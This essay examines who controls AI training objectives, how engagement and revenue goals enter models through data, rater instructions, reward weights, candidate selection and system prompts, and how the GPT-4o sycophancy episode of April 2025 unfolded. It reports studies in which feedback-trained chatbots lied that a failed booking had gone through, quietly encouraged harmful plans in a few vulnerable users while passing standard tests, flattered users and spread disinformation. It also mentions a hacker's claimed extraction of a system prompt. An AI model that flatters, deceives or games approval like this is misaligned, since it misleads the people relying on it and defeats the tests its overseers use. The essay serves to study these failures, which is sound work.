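# Separating control of AI training objectives from revenue-driven business units

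## What is a training objective, and what would it mean to separate control of it?

A training objective is what a company optimises an AI model or ranking system to achieve. The company may have written it down, or an outsider may have to infer it from the signals that engineers use to score the system's output. Chatbots, search engines and social media feeds all have training objectives, and people inside the companies that run them choose those objectives. Separating control of the objective means keeping those people apart, to some degree, from the teams responsible for usage and revenue.

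Suppose a company runs a chatbot that lets users rate each answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the product team wants to use the ratings in the next round of training. The team has a decent argument, since people who click thumbs down have usually had a bad answer. A researcher objects that people also approve of answers that agree with them, so the ratings may teach the model sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or siding with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. Someone must decide whether to use the ratings and how much weight to give them. The dispute over separation is about who should make that decision and whom they should answer to. OpenAI faced a choice of this sort in April 2025, when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training of GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days.

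### How a model gets from raw text to release

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a passage plausibly but makes a poor assistant. The next stage, post-training, shapes how the model behaves with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a detailed public account of this sequence.

Human writers or existing models first produce a broad set of ideal responses, and engineers train the base model to imitate them. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and each response gets a score, called a reward signal. The training software then adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats this process over many prompts.

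One score is rarely enough. OpenAI lists several things its staff consider when they define reward signals: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's written rules, and whether users like them. Engineers have to combine such scores somehow, and the simplest way is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is one reward signal, each w is its reward weight, and R is the total that training pushes upward. Real systems may combine scores in more complicated ways, but the sum is enough to show why weights matter. Suppose an accurate but unwelcome answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.95. With weights of 0.8 on correctness and 0.2 on approval, the accurate answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.67. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, by about 0.78 to 0.65. It overtakes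 the accurate answer when approval carries a little over a third of the total weight. Changing the weights can therefore make training favor flattery even if nobody redefines a correct answer or decides that flattery is good.

This process produces a candidate, a version of the model that might replace the current one. At OpenAI, engineers often test many small training changes separately and then merge them into a single candidate. Staff run the candidate on fixed sets of test questions covering mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced colleagues talk to it at length, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Others test it for dangerous behaviour. If the candidate still looks promising, the company runs an A/B test, in which a small number of randomly chosen users get the new version and analysts compare them with everyone else. They look at thumbs up and down,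 which of two side-by-side responses people prefer, and patterns of use.

Someone then decides whether to release the model. A launch gate is a check that a model must pass before release. Many tests are not gates, because a poor result is reported but doesn't stop the launch.

### Ranking objectives and written specifications

Feeds and search engines have a more compact equivalent, called the ranking objective. Their software scores each post, video or page in a pool for a particular user and shows the highest scorers first. The ranking objective is the quantity the software maximises when it orders these items. It might be the chance of a click, the expected minutes of viewing, a panel's rating of quality, or a weighted mixture of these. Clicks and minutes are engagement metrics, as is the share of users who come back each day. A mixture raises the same problem as the chatbot's reward,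 because someone has to decide how many clicks a minute of viewing is worth.

Chatbot companies also publish model specifications, which are written statements of how their models should behave. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024 and reorganised it in October 2026 around five values. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists these as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its specification a constitution. According to Constantin, Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

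The two companies also describe different uses for these documents. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". It is meant mainly for human readers and usually describes behavior up to three months ahead of what the company's models do. Anthropic wrote its constitution primarily for the model. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the text to generate training material, including rankings of possible responses and sample responses that fit the company's stated values. An edit to such a document can therefore change the training data fairly directly.

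Even so, a specification and a training objective can differ. The Model Spec includes a commitment, under the heading "No other objectives", that OpenAI describes as an intention to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. Whether training matches that intention depends on the signals and weights, which the Spec does not contain. OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour inconsistent with the document, and says it treats such cases as serious bugs. Anthropic likewise asks readers to keep in mind the gap between its intentions and how its models behave.

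### Six decisions that make up control

In practice, control of a training objective consists of at least six decisions, and a company can give each to a different person.

| Decision | What it settles | In the thumbs-up case |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | How the model ought to behave | Whether flattery counts as a fault |
| Choosing reward signals | Which scores enter training | Whether the clicks go in at all |
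| Setting reward weights | How much each score counts | Whether approval carries a tenth of the total or a third |
| Choosing test metrics | What counts as success before release | Whether anyone measures sycophancy |
| Picking the candidate | Which trained version goes forward | Whether the best-liked version beats the most accurate |
| Approving launch | Whether that version reaches the public | Whether testers' doubts can stop a release that users like |

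The objective-setting team is the group of people who make the first three decisions, or who choose a ranking objective, though few companies would use that title. The other three decisions matter because they can undo the first three. A team may write a good specification and pick good signals, but if a sales director chooses among the finished candidates by daily return rate, then return rate has become part of the objective, even though the selection happens after training.

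Test metrics deserve more suspicion than they usually get. If user approval is both a reward signal and the main measure in the A/B test, a model that has learned to win approval will tend to pass. Passing shows that training worked, but not whether approval was the right thing to train for.

Control also differs from influence. A product manager can propose a signal, supply the data for it and argue for it without controlling the objective, as long as someone else can refuse. A team with the formal right to refuse has little control, however, if that manager sets its budget, pay or promotions.

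### Degrees of separation

Much of the vocabulary for keeping parts of a company apart comes from telecoms regulation. A telephone company that owns the lines into people's homes often also sells service to households, competing with firms that must rent those lines from it, so it has a reason to treat them badly. The economist Martin Cave set out a range of remedies in *Six Degrees of Separation* (2006). *Three forms of BT Separation* (Cadman, 2016) describes the range as running from separate accounts, the least intrusive, to separate owners.

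In an AI company, the objective-setting team would correspond roughly to the network business, and the revenue unit (any team that answers for sales, subscriptions, advertising income or user growth) to the retail arm. The analogy is loose because telecoms separation protects rival firms, which notice when their orders arrive late, while a person who receives a flattering answer may never notice a problem. Separate accounts, the weakest form of separation in telecoms, also do little for a team that has nothing to sell, so the scale for an AI company more sensibly starts with separate reporting lines.

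Changing the reporting lines moves the objective-setting team from the head of product to, say, the head of research. A different manager now writes its appraisals and hears its disputes first, but very little else changes. Its members see the same growth charts and own the same shares, and the chief executive still has authority over both managers.

Information barriers limit what each side can see. The people who pick a candidate model might receive its accuracy scores but not the forecast of its effect on subscriptions. A barrier can also keep a sales team from learning which signals are under discussion, so that it cannot lobby over them. These barriers are awkward to design because the same A/B test produces evidence about both whether a model helps people and whether it makes money.

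Functional separation puts these measures together and adds more. The unit has its own management, staff rules and information barriers but stays inside the company. ERG (2007), an opinion from Europe's national telecoms regulators, lists the usual components:

- staff who may not divide their time between the unit and another department
- restrictions on managers moving from the unit to the rest of the group
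- separate offices and separate information systems
- pay incentives, in a unit whose business incentives rest on its own performance and not the whole company's

At an AI company, the last item would mean that nobody who sets reward weights earns a bonus for user growth. ERG also notes a limit to separation. The company as a whole still decides on very large investments, such as a national fibre network, because it must raise the money. For an AI laboratory, the equivalent investment is presumably computing power.

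Legal separation turns the unit into a distinct company with its own board, though the group still owns it. Two examples are the UK's ring-fencing rule for large banks and the telecoms regulator Ofcom's 2016 plan for Openreach, BT's network arm. As Cadman describes the Openreach plan, the subsidiary's directors would have a duty in company law to follow its stated purpose, its chief executive would report only to its own board, and it would preferably employ its own staff and own its assets. The parent would still appoint and remove directors, in consultation with the regulator, and would set a "financial envelope" of spending limits and profit targets. An AI company could in principle place its specification and reward signals in a subsidiary like this, with a stated purpose that concerns users' interests.

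Structural separation gives the unit different owners. Ofcom's definition, which the Italian network operator FiberCop reproduces, requires that the separated companies have no significant common ownership and that restrictions keep each from re-entering the other's line of business. An AI company would take its objectives from an organisation its shareholders did not own. Some tie would probably remain, because somebody has to pay that organisation.

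Usage varies, and FiberCop warns that European law uses "functional separation" flexibly enough to seem to include legal separation. The difference affects who can overrule whom. With new reporting lines, information barriers or functional separation, one chief executive still runs both sides and can settle any dispute in favour of revenue. Legal separation can give the unit its own chief executive, but the same owners still want a return. Cadman argues that in telecoms, every form short of structural separation leaves the firm's fundamental incentive unchanged. It limits the firm's ability to act on that incentive, because dealings between the two sides become easier to see.

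A company can choose different degrees of separation for different decisions. It could leave reward signals with a mixed team of researchers and product staff and give launch approval to a functionally separate unit, or it could give the separate unit control of reward signals and leave launch approval with the mixed team. These are very different arrangements, though both could be called separation.

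### Setting objectives, checking safety and selling the product

Setting a model's objectives and reviewing its safety are different jobs, though discussions of AI companies often treat the people who do them as one group. An objective-setting team chooses what the model should be good at and how it should treat people. Safety reviewers check whether a particular model crosses a limit, for instance by giving real help to someone who wants to build a weapon. OpenAI has a separate document for each job. Its Preparedness Framework covers severe risks from advanced capabilities and the safeguards they require, while its Model Spec covers, in OpenAI's words, how models should behave "across a wide range of situations".

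A safety reviewer with a veto can reject a bad candidate model but has no power to produce a better one. Many possible models will pass the same safety checks, some of them blunt and some ingratiating, and whoever controls the signals, the weights and the selection chooses among them. So a company could have a fully independent safety department and still let its growth team set the training objective. It could also insulate the people who set the objective but leave the launch decision to the sales team.

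The line between reviewing a model and shaping its behavior can move. In spring 2025, the safety evaluations that could block a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users. Tests for deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) served more to track progress. After the GPT-4o update, the company committed to treating deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release. This gave reviewers a say over matters that had previously belonged to the people shaping the model's behavior, but it did not give them control of the reward weights.

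The third job belongs to revenue units, which find out what people will pay for and sell it to them. They know things the other two groups don't, such as which customers left and what they complained about, but they also have a stake in which objective is chosen. In the thumbs-up case, the product team can accurately report that users like the new version, and a safety reviewer that it helps nobody build a weapon, but neither report settles whether the model should be trained to be liked.

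## How do revenue goals get into a model?

Some companies set out to build an engaging chatbot and say so. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of improving "user engagement breadth and depth". Breadth is how regularly people use the product, and depth is how much its users use it. At other companies, engagement goals can get into a model even if no written objective mentions them, through the training data, the instructions to raters, the use of customer feedback, the reward weights, the choice among finished candidate models, or the instructions a model receives after training.

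### Training data and raters' instructions

Early in post-training, a model learns by imitating examples, so choosing the examples shapes the model. Meta's engineers take prompts from real conversations, have models write several responses to each, score the responses, and keep the best one if it scores above a threshold. The next model then learns to imitate the responses they kept. Two of the scoring models that Nie and colleagues used for this step predict whether the user will continue chatting within ten minutes and whether they will give a thumbs up. Engagement therefore influenced which examples the model learned from before reinforcement learning began, and a rule barring engagement from the reward signals would not have prevented this.

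Raters are another way in. Companies pay people to compare pairs of responses, then train a reward model to predict which one a rater would choose. Under the usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, the choice depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the guidelines tell raters to favour the more engaging response, and raters choose it over an equally accurate but duller one 60% of the time. The reward model learns to score the engaging response higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards more engaging responses. Meta asked its annotators to rank responses by how engaging they were, and made the model trained on those rankings the main component of the reward.

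Rating guidelines are routine documents, so a product manager could ask for a new line in them without anyone thinking of it as a change to the training objective. Raters can also introduce a bias without being instructed to. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that if raters tend to favour responses that affirm a user's stated view, the learned reward will favour agreement too.

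### User feedback as a reward

User feedback can be used without raters. An early public example is *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), which describes work on Chai, an app whose users talk to invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. The researchers trained a small model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a response without asking for a replacement. The chatbot then drafted four responses at each turn, and the app showed the one that the small model scored highest.

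In a thirty-day trial on new users, this raised retention by 30% relative to the same chatbot without the scorer. A scorer that predicted only whether the conversation would continue lengthened conversations by 24% and raised retention by 12%. One that predicted only whether the user would accept the response lengthened them by 4% but raised retention by 25%. "Engagement" therefore covers more than one target, and a company that wants people to return might train on something quite different from a company that wants longer conversations. Irvine and colleagues evaluated the chatbot by conversation length, retries, star ratings and retention, so we can't tell from the trial whether the conversations did people any good.

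Meta later used feedback to change a model itself. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several reactions available in the Meta AI assistant and chose the heart emoji, partly because it correlated most strongly with retention. A ten-point rise in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. Retention therefore influenced the choice of reward signal, although the signal itself recorded only hearts. OpenAI added a similar kind of signal, thumbs-up data, to GPT-4o's training in April 2025.

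### What models learn from approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with simulated users that show how far this can go. The researchers started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs up or down. The researchers retrained the chatbot on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle.

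The experiments used four settings: therapy-like talk, travel and other bookings, advice about a risky act, and political questions. In the booking setting, the chatbot's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot lower when it admitted the error, and it learned to say the booking had gone through. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage people who wanted to take drugs or steal.

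Every user in those experiments rewarded bad behaviour, which is implausible for therapy. So the researchers reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users written as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users from hints in their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Its average behaviour would look fine, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change.

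The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were disappointing. Mixing in safety data, up to three quarters of the training set, had little effect. Using another model to filter out conversations that looked harmful helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about the reservation and began talking people out of the trip.

A newer experiment isolates the cause better. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They kept the training recipe fixed and varied the share of users who wanted this reassurance from 0% to 50%. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had already given a verdict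 on each post.

Before training, the model endorsed about 34% of the posters whom the community had judged at fault. That figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in validation-seekers' share of the training pool. With no validation-seekers, it didn't change. The drift therefore came from the mix of users, not from learning from user reactions alone. This matters for the argument about separation because someone chooses that mix.

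The model could still distinguish, as well as before, between posters who were at fault and those who weren't, but it had become more likely to side with either group, even when posters asked it to be honest. Its endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points among those who asked for honesty and 13 points among those who didn't.

Zhang and colleagues reproduced both this pattern and the seemingly conflicting one from Williams and colleagues, whose model singled out a few victims. Their model lowered its standards for all users when it could not tell what a user wanted, but mostly flattered users who wanted validation when the user's goal was stated during training. A chatbot with a long memory of its users may be closer to the second condition, though neither group tested this.

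### Training on sales, votes and clicks

Approval is at best a stand-in for revenue. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on something closer to commercial success. Two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign messages for candidates, and social media posts about news stories. A simulated audience of 20 personas compared two messages at a time, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. In one version, they also trained the models to predict the audience's thoughts. They then used GPT-4o to check the messages for misbehaviour.

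| Model and task, trained with audience comments | Win rate against the untrained model | Misbehaviour checked | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
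| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper is best known for its relative figures, such as a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. That figure reflects Qwen's change from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, a serious increase that sounds rather different in absolute terms. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deception, but the two numbers come from different training runs.

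Misbehaviour rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misbehaviour. In the tenth, a large exception, the Llama model became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. Qwen's results also fit poorly with the idea of a bargain, because its sales pitches became less accurate without selling noticeably better. I therefore read these results as evidence that training for commercial success often damages honesty, not as evidence of a fixed exchange rate between the two.

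Selling does not have to be a side effect. *Learning to Sell* trained a model directly on the seller's surplus in simulated markets.

The 30-billion-parameter model in *Learning to Sell* (2026) extracted more surplus than general-purpose models with over a trillion parameters. It had no instructions on how to match products to buyers, and learned from the reward alone to find those who would pay most.

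### How far simulated users limit the results

Simulated users can write much more than real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares simulated and real customers of a customer-service agent. The median real customer wrote 19 words in total and took three turns, while the median simulated customer wrote 111 words and took six. A chatbot trained on simulated customers therefore gets far more text from which to guess what someone wants.

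Williams and colleagues call their risky-advice setting unrealistic but defend the others as plausible for certain minorities of users. Much of that defence rests on their 2% result, which requires only a few people to reward bad behaviour. But real users who are lied to about a booking find out at the airport, and some of them leave. This gives a company a commercial reason to stop the lying, which the two-turn simulation leaves out.

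Some evidence comes from outside the simulations. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, and the participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases. This supports the claim that the training made the pitches more persuasive to humans, though it doesn't test how often such pitches mislead. Zhang and colleagues examined six usable models that other teams had trained for empathy and released. When posters who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the models endorsed them more often than their base models did, but those models differ from their bases in several ways at once. Together, the experiments establish that the mechanism exists and usually has harmful effects, but they don't show how large the effect is in a commercial chatbot.

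### What a new signal does to the old ones

Reward weights determine how much each of these signals influences training. In the weighted sum R = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ, signal i's share of the total weight W is wᵢ/W. Adding another signal with weight v multiplies every existing share by W/(W + v), so accuracy counts for less even if nobody lowers its weight.

The old signals' share matters even though the formula leaves their absolute push unchanged. Engineers limit how far training may move a model from its starting point, and the signals compete for that limited movement.

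Han and colleagues tested this on real users. They kept helpfulness at a weight of 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and gave predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At 0.3, helpfulness falls from 70% of the total weight to 54% and safety from 30% to 23%. (Their system applied each reward to its own set of prompts, so the shares describe the division of training effort and not the score of any single response.)

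| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The last column shows an odd side effect. People often leave a heart as they end a chat, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes when the user wasn't leaving. Hearts are also rare, and the 28% gain raised them from about 0.10% of messages to 0.13%. A 16% fall in the helpfulness score seems a large loss for such a small gain, and Han and colleagues preferred the middle setting.

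Shapira and colleagues supply the general rule. When training pressure is light, a trait changes in proportion to its covariance with the reward, measured across the responses the model would have given anyway. For a weighted sum, that covariance is

Cov(g, R) = w₁Cov(g, r₁) + … + wₙCov(g, rₙ)

where g is the trait, say flattery. Suppose flattery has a covariance of −0.1 with the correctness score and +0.2 with user approval. Training then reduces flattery as long as approval has less than a third of the weight, and increases it beyond that point.

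Covariance also depends on how widely a score varies. An engineer who doubles the range of the approval score in effect doubles its weight, even if the listed weights stay the same. Anyone who wants to control the weights therefore has to control the scaling too.

### Selection among candidates

Training usually leaves a company with several models to choose from. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a typical selection process. Staff took a version every 100 training steps, screened the versions on 19 test cases, tried the better ones in the product, and ran A/B tests on those that remained. Companies also use A/B tests to choose training methods. Nie and colleagues switched to a different reinforcement learning algorithm because it produced more engagement in A/B tests.

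To see the effect of selection, suppose ten candidate models differ by chance in engagement, E, and sycophancy, S. Both variables follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.5. Engagement is not part of any reward signal, but a product team runs an A/B test and launches the candidate with the highest E.

By picking the most engaging of ten candidates, the team gains an average of 1.54 standard deviations of engagement, the expected maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. If engagement and sycophancy have a correlation of 0.5, sycophancy rises by half as much, or 0.77 standard deviations. If the team repeats this for five rounds, each starting from the last winner and with fresh variation of the same size, sycophancy rises by about 3.8 standard deviations in total. Fewer than one in ten thousand of the original candidates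 would have been that sycophantic.

The team could instead choose the candidate with the highest E − 0.5S. This quantity is uncorrelated with S, so on average the winner is no more sycophantic than the rest. Its standard deviation is √0.75, or 0.87, and the expected gain in engagement is 0.87 × 1.54 = 1.33, which is 87% of the gain from choosing on E alone.

| What the team selects on | Engagement gained per round | Sycophancy gained per round |
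|---|---|---|
| E alone | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| E − 0.5S, with S measured exactly | 1.33 | 0 |
| E − 0.5S, with random error in S as large as S's own variation | 1.15 | 0 |
| E with a penalty on the half of S that the test detects | 1.44 | 0.41 |

The remedy depends on measuring S. Random error in the measurement is tolerable, since it reduces engagement but doesn't bring the drift back. A blind spot in the test is much worse. The last row shows a case where sycophancy has two independent and equally important parts, and the company's test detects only one. The team removes the drift in the part it can detect, but more than half of the total drift remains. Blind spots are a realistic worry, because the standard benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues tried also failed to detect the change in their model.

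The example also assumes that the A/B test is exact, but noise in a real test would shrink both gains by the same proportion. Fresh variation might also run out after a few rounds. The example uses a normal distribution for convenience, but Shapira and colleagues prove a version without it for picking the best of N responses: the average change in any trait equals N times the trait's covariance with the (N − 1)th power of a response's rank, where rank runs from 0 to 1. The same algebra applies to picking among models.

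The correlation of 0.5 is invented, and in real products it may even be negative. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations lasted more than twice as long on average after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. However, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week trial, with about 6,700 users in each group, in which a model trained on behavioural signals raised the share of users who returned within a week by 2.6 percentage points but did not change the time they spent in conversation. People may come back to a chatbot because it is useful, and selecting for that kind of engagement could be harmless or even beneficial.

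Live tests also catch mistakes that a company would otherwise miss. The twelfth version of Meta's character model won 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic according to the company's own reward model, but with real users, engagement breadth barely moved and depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that it had trained too hard against an unreliable score. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) gives another reason to run both benchmarks and A/B tests. Every candidate gets the same questions in a benchmark, while people in an A/B test change what they ask depending on the model they get, so the two methods can rank the same candidates differently, and neither always finds the best one.

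Companies can measure quality in the live test as well. *SAGE* (2026) describes a job-search system that scores the relevance of results separately from clicks. In one incident, its measure of poor results rose by 40% in a week, while the nearest engagement metric, the ratio of dismissed jobs to applications, barely changed.

Restricting access to the reward signals alone therefore doesn't stop revenue goals from entering through model selection. A company could bar its revenue units from seeing or changing any signal or weight, let a product team judged on daily use choose among the candidate models, and still get the drift in the first row of the table, even if the objective-setting team did nothing wrong. The company could keep engagement data out of that choice, or it could apply the penalised rule, which uses the data and gives up little. But the penalised rule needs someone to take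 responsibility for the sycophancy test and set the size of the penalty, and a manager whose bonus depends on E has a reason to prefer a small penalty.

### System prompts

A company can also change a model's behaviour after launch without retraining it, by using a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested the effects of such instructions in two experiments in which 2,012 people each chose an e-book to receive. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored.

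When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one. When researchers instructed the chatbot to steer people towards those books, 61.2% chose one. The results did not differ significantly among five leading models from different developers, so any care those developers took over training objectives did not prevent the effect.

Companies can use a model's instructions to increase engagement as well as sales. A few lines in a system prompt are often enough to set a persona. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment on a live platform in which a relational persona raised the number of sessions by about 7% and the time users spent by about 11%.

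Users have some defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a request of about thirty tokens (short words or pieces of words) removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested, except when the sponsored products were harmful. But users have to suspect the bias first, and most of the people steered by Salvi and colleagues' chatbots did not notice. Editing a system prompt requires no training run and can bypass a launch gate designed for new models, so a company that separates control of training must also decide who may edit system prompts.

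## What happened in the GPT-4o update of April 2025?

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users excessively. The company published an account of what happened within about a week. In November, the New York Times published a fuller one, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The two accounts agree on the order of events but not on how clearly staff had warned of the problem.

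### OpenAI's account

The April update combined the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal with several other changes, including fresher data and a new way of using memory. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company did not disclose what the primary signal measured or how heavily it weighted the user feedback.

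Changes that are harmless individually can do damage together, so testing each one separately could miss the problem. In the earlier example, training reduces flattery as long as user approval has less than a third of the total reward weight. Suppose approval starts at 25% and three changes each raise its share by four percentage points. An engineer who tests any one change finds approval at 29% and flattery still falling. With all three, approval reaches 37% and training begins to increase flattery. These numbers are all invented for illustration.

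The combined model also passed the fixed tests before release, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy either. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of that process. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' vague unease and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

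OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Staff changed the system prompt that night, which OpenAI says removed much of the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The original system prompt may have contributed to the problem. Fortune (2025) reports that a well-known hacker, Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have extracted the prompt and found an instruction to "match the user's vibe". This claim rests on one person's post on X, but if true, it would help explain why a new prompt worked so quickly.

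### What employees told the New York Times

OpenAI began to change how it measured success two years before the update, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told them that in early 2023 the company hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered, because until then a demonstration had been considered good if it impressed people with the research. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure.

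Engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested those with users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for a "vibe check". A team member told the reporters that HH seemed off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI released HH despite these concerns.

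When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to GG, a version from late March. Its first, short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes GG as having "more balanced behavior". But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

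The two accounts conflict over how specific the warning was. OpenAI describes testers who had a feeling about the model's tone, while the employees describe a team that had identified sycophancy and was discussing it by name. Both could be true if nobody presented the team's concern as a formal finding to the people who approved the launch. The difference matters because a vague warning suggests that a test was missing, while a specific warning that managers overrode suggests that the people who raised it lacked authority.

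GG also complicates the technical explanation, because a signal introduced in April cannot account for a model that was already sycophantic in March. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), in the Wall Street Journal, traces GPT-4o's sycophancy to a broader internal shift towards user feedback. The longer text of the report, reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), describes a method that staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on the users' choices.

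Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily in this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe. User approval had therefore been shaping GPT-4o since before its first release in May 2024, and the thumbs data added to that influence.

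### The changes OpenAI promised

OpenAI's post-mortem committed the company to several changes:

- approving the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and blocking a launch over bad behaviour "even when metrics like A/B testing look good"
- adding sycophancy tests to the release process, and improving its other tests and A/B experiments
- giving more weight to the judgement of people who talk to the model before release
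- letting some volunteers try certain updates early
- checking more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy
- announcing even subtle updates, along with their known limitations

The first item is the most important. It is a step towards a veto, but it doesn't specify who may stop a launch or whether a product executive can overrule them.

In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That aim is sensible, since people may tire of flattery, but satisfaction is still a form of approval, and a company measuring it over weeks will be tempted to use return rates. HH had good return rates, at least over the length of an A/B test.

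### Reported harms

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. One man came to believe he was living in a simulated reality, and another came to believe he had invented a formula that would break the internet.

HH was in general use for only about four days, so it cannot have caused most of this. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no human had. Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April, had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. If the model contributed to these cases, the versions before and after HH matter more than HH.

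It is harder to establish whether it did contribute. The reporters' cases have no comparison group, and OpenAI maintains that the causal role of chatbots is unsettled. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but lonely or distressed people may use it more. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure suggests how many vulnerable people use the chatbot, but not how many it made ill. Still, a company trying to raise daily use has good reason to find out whether heavy use does harm.

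### Would a veto, a test or separation have changed the outcome?

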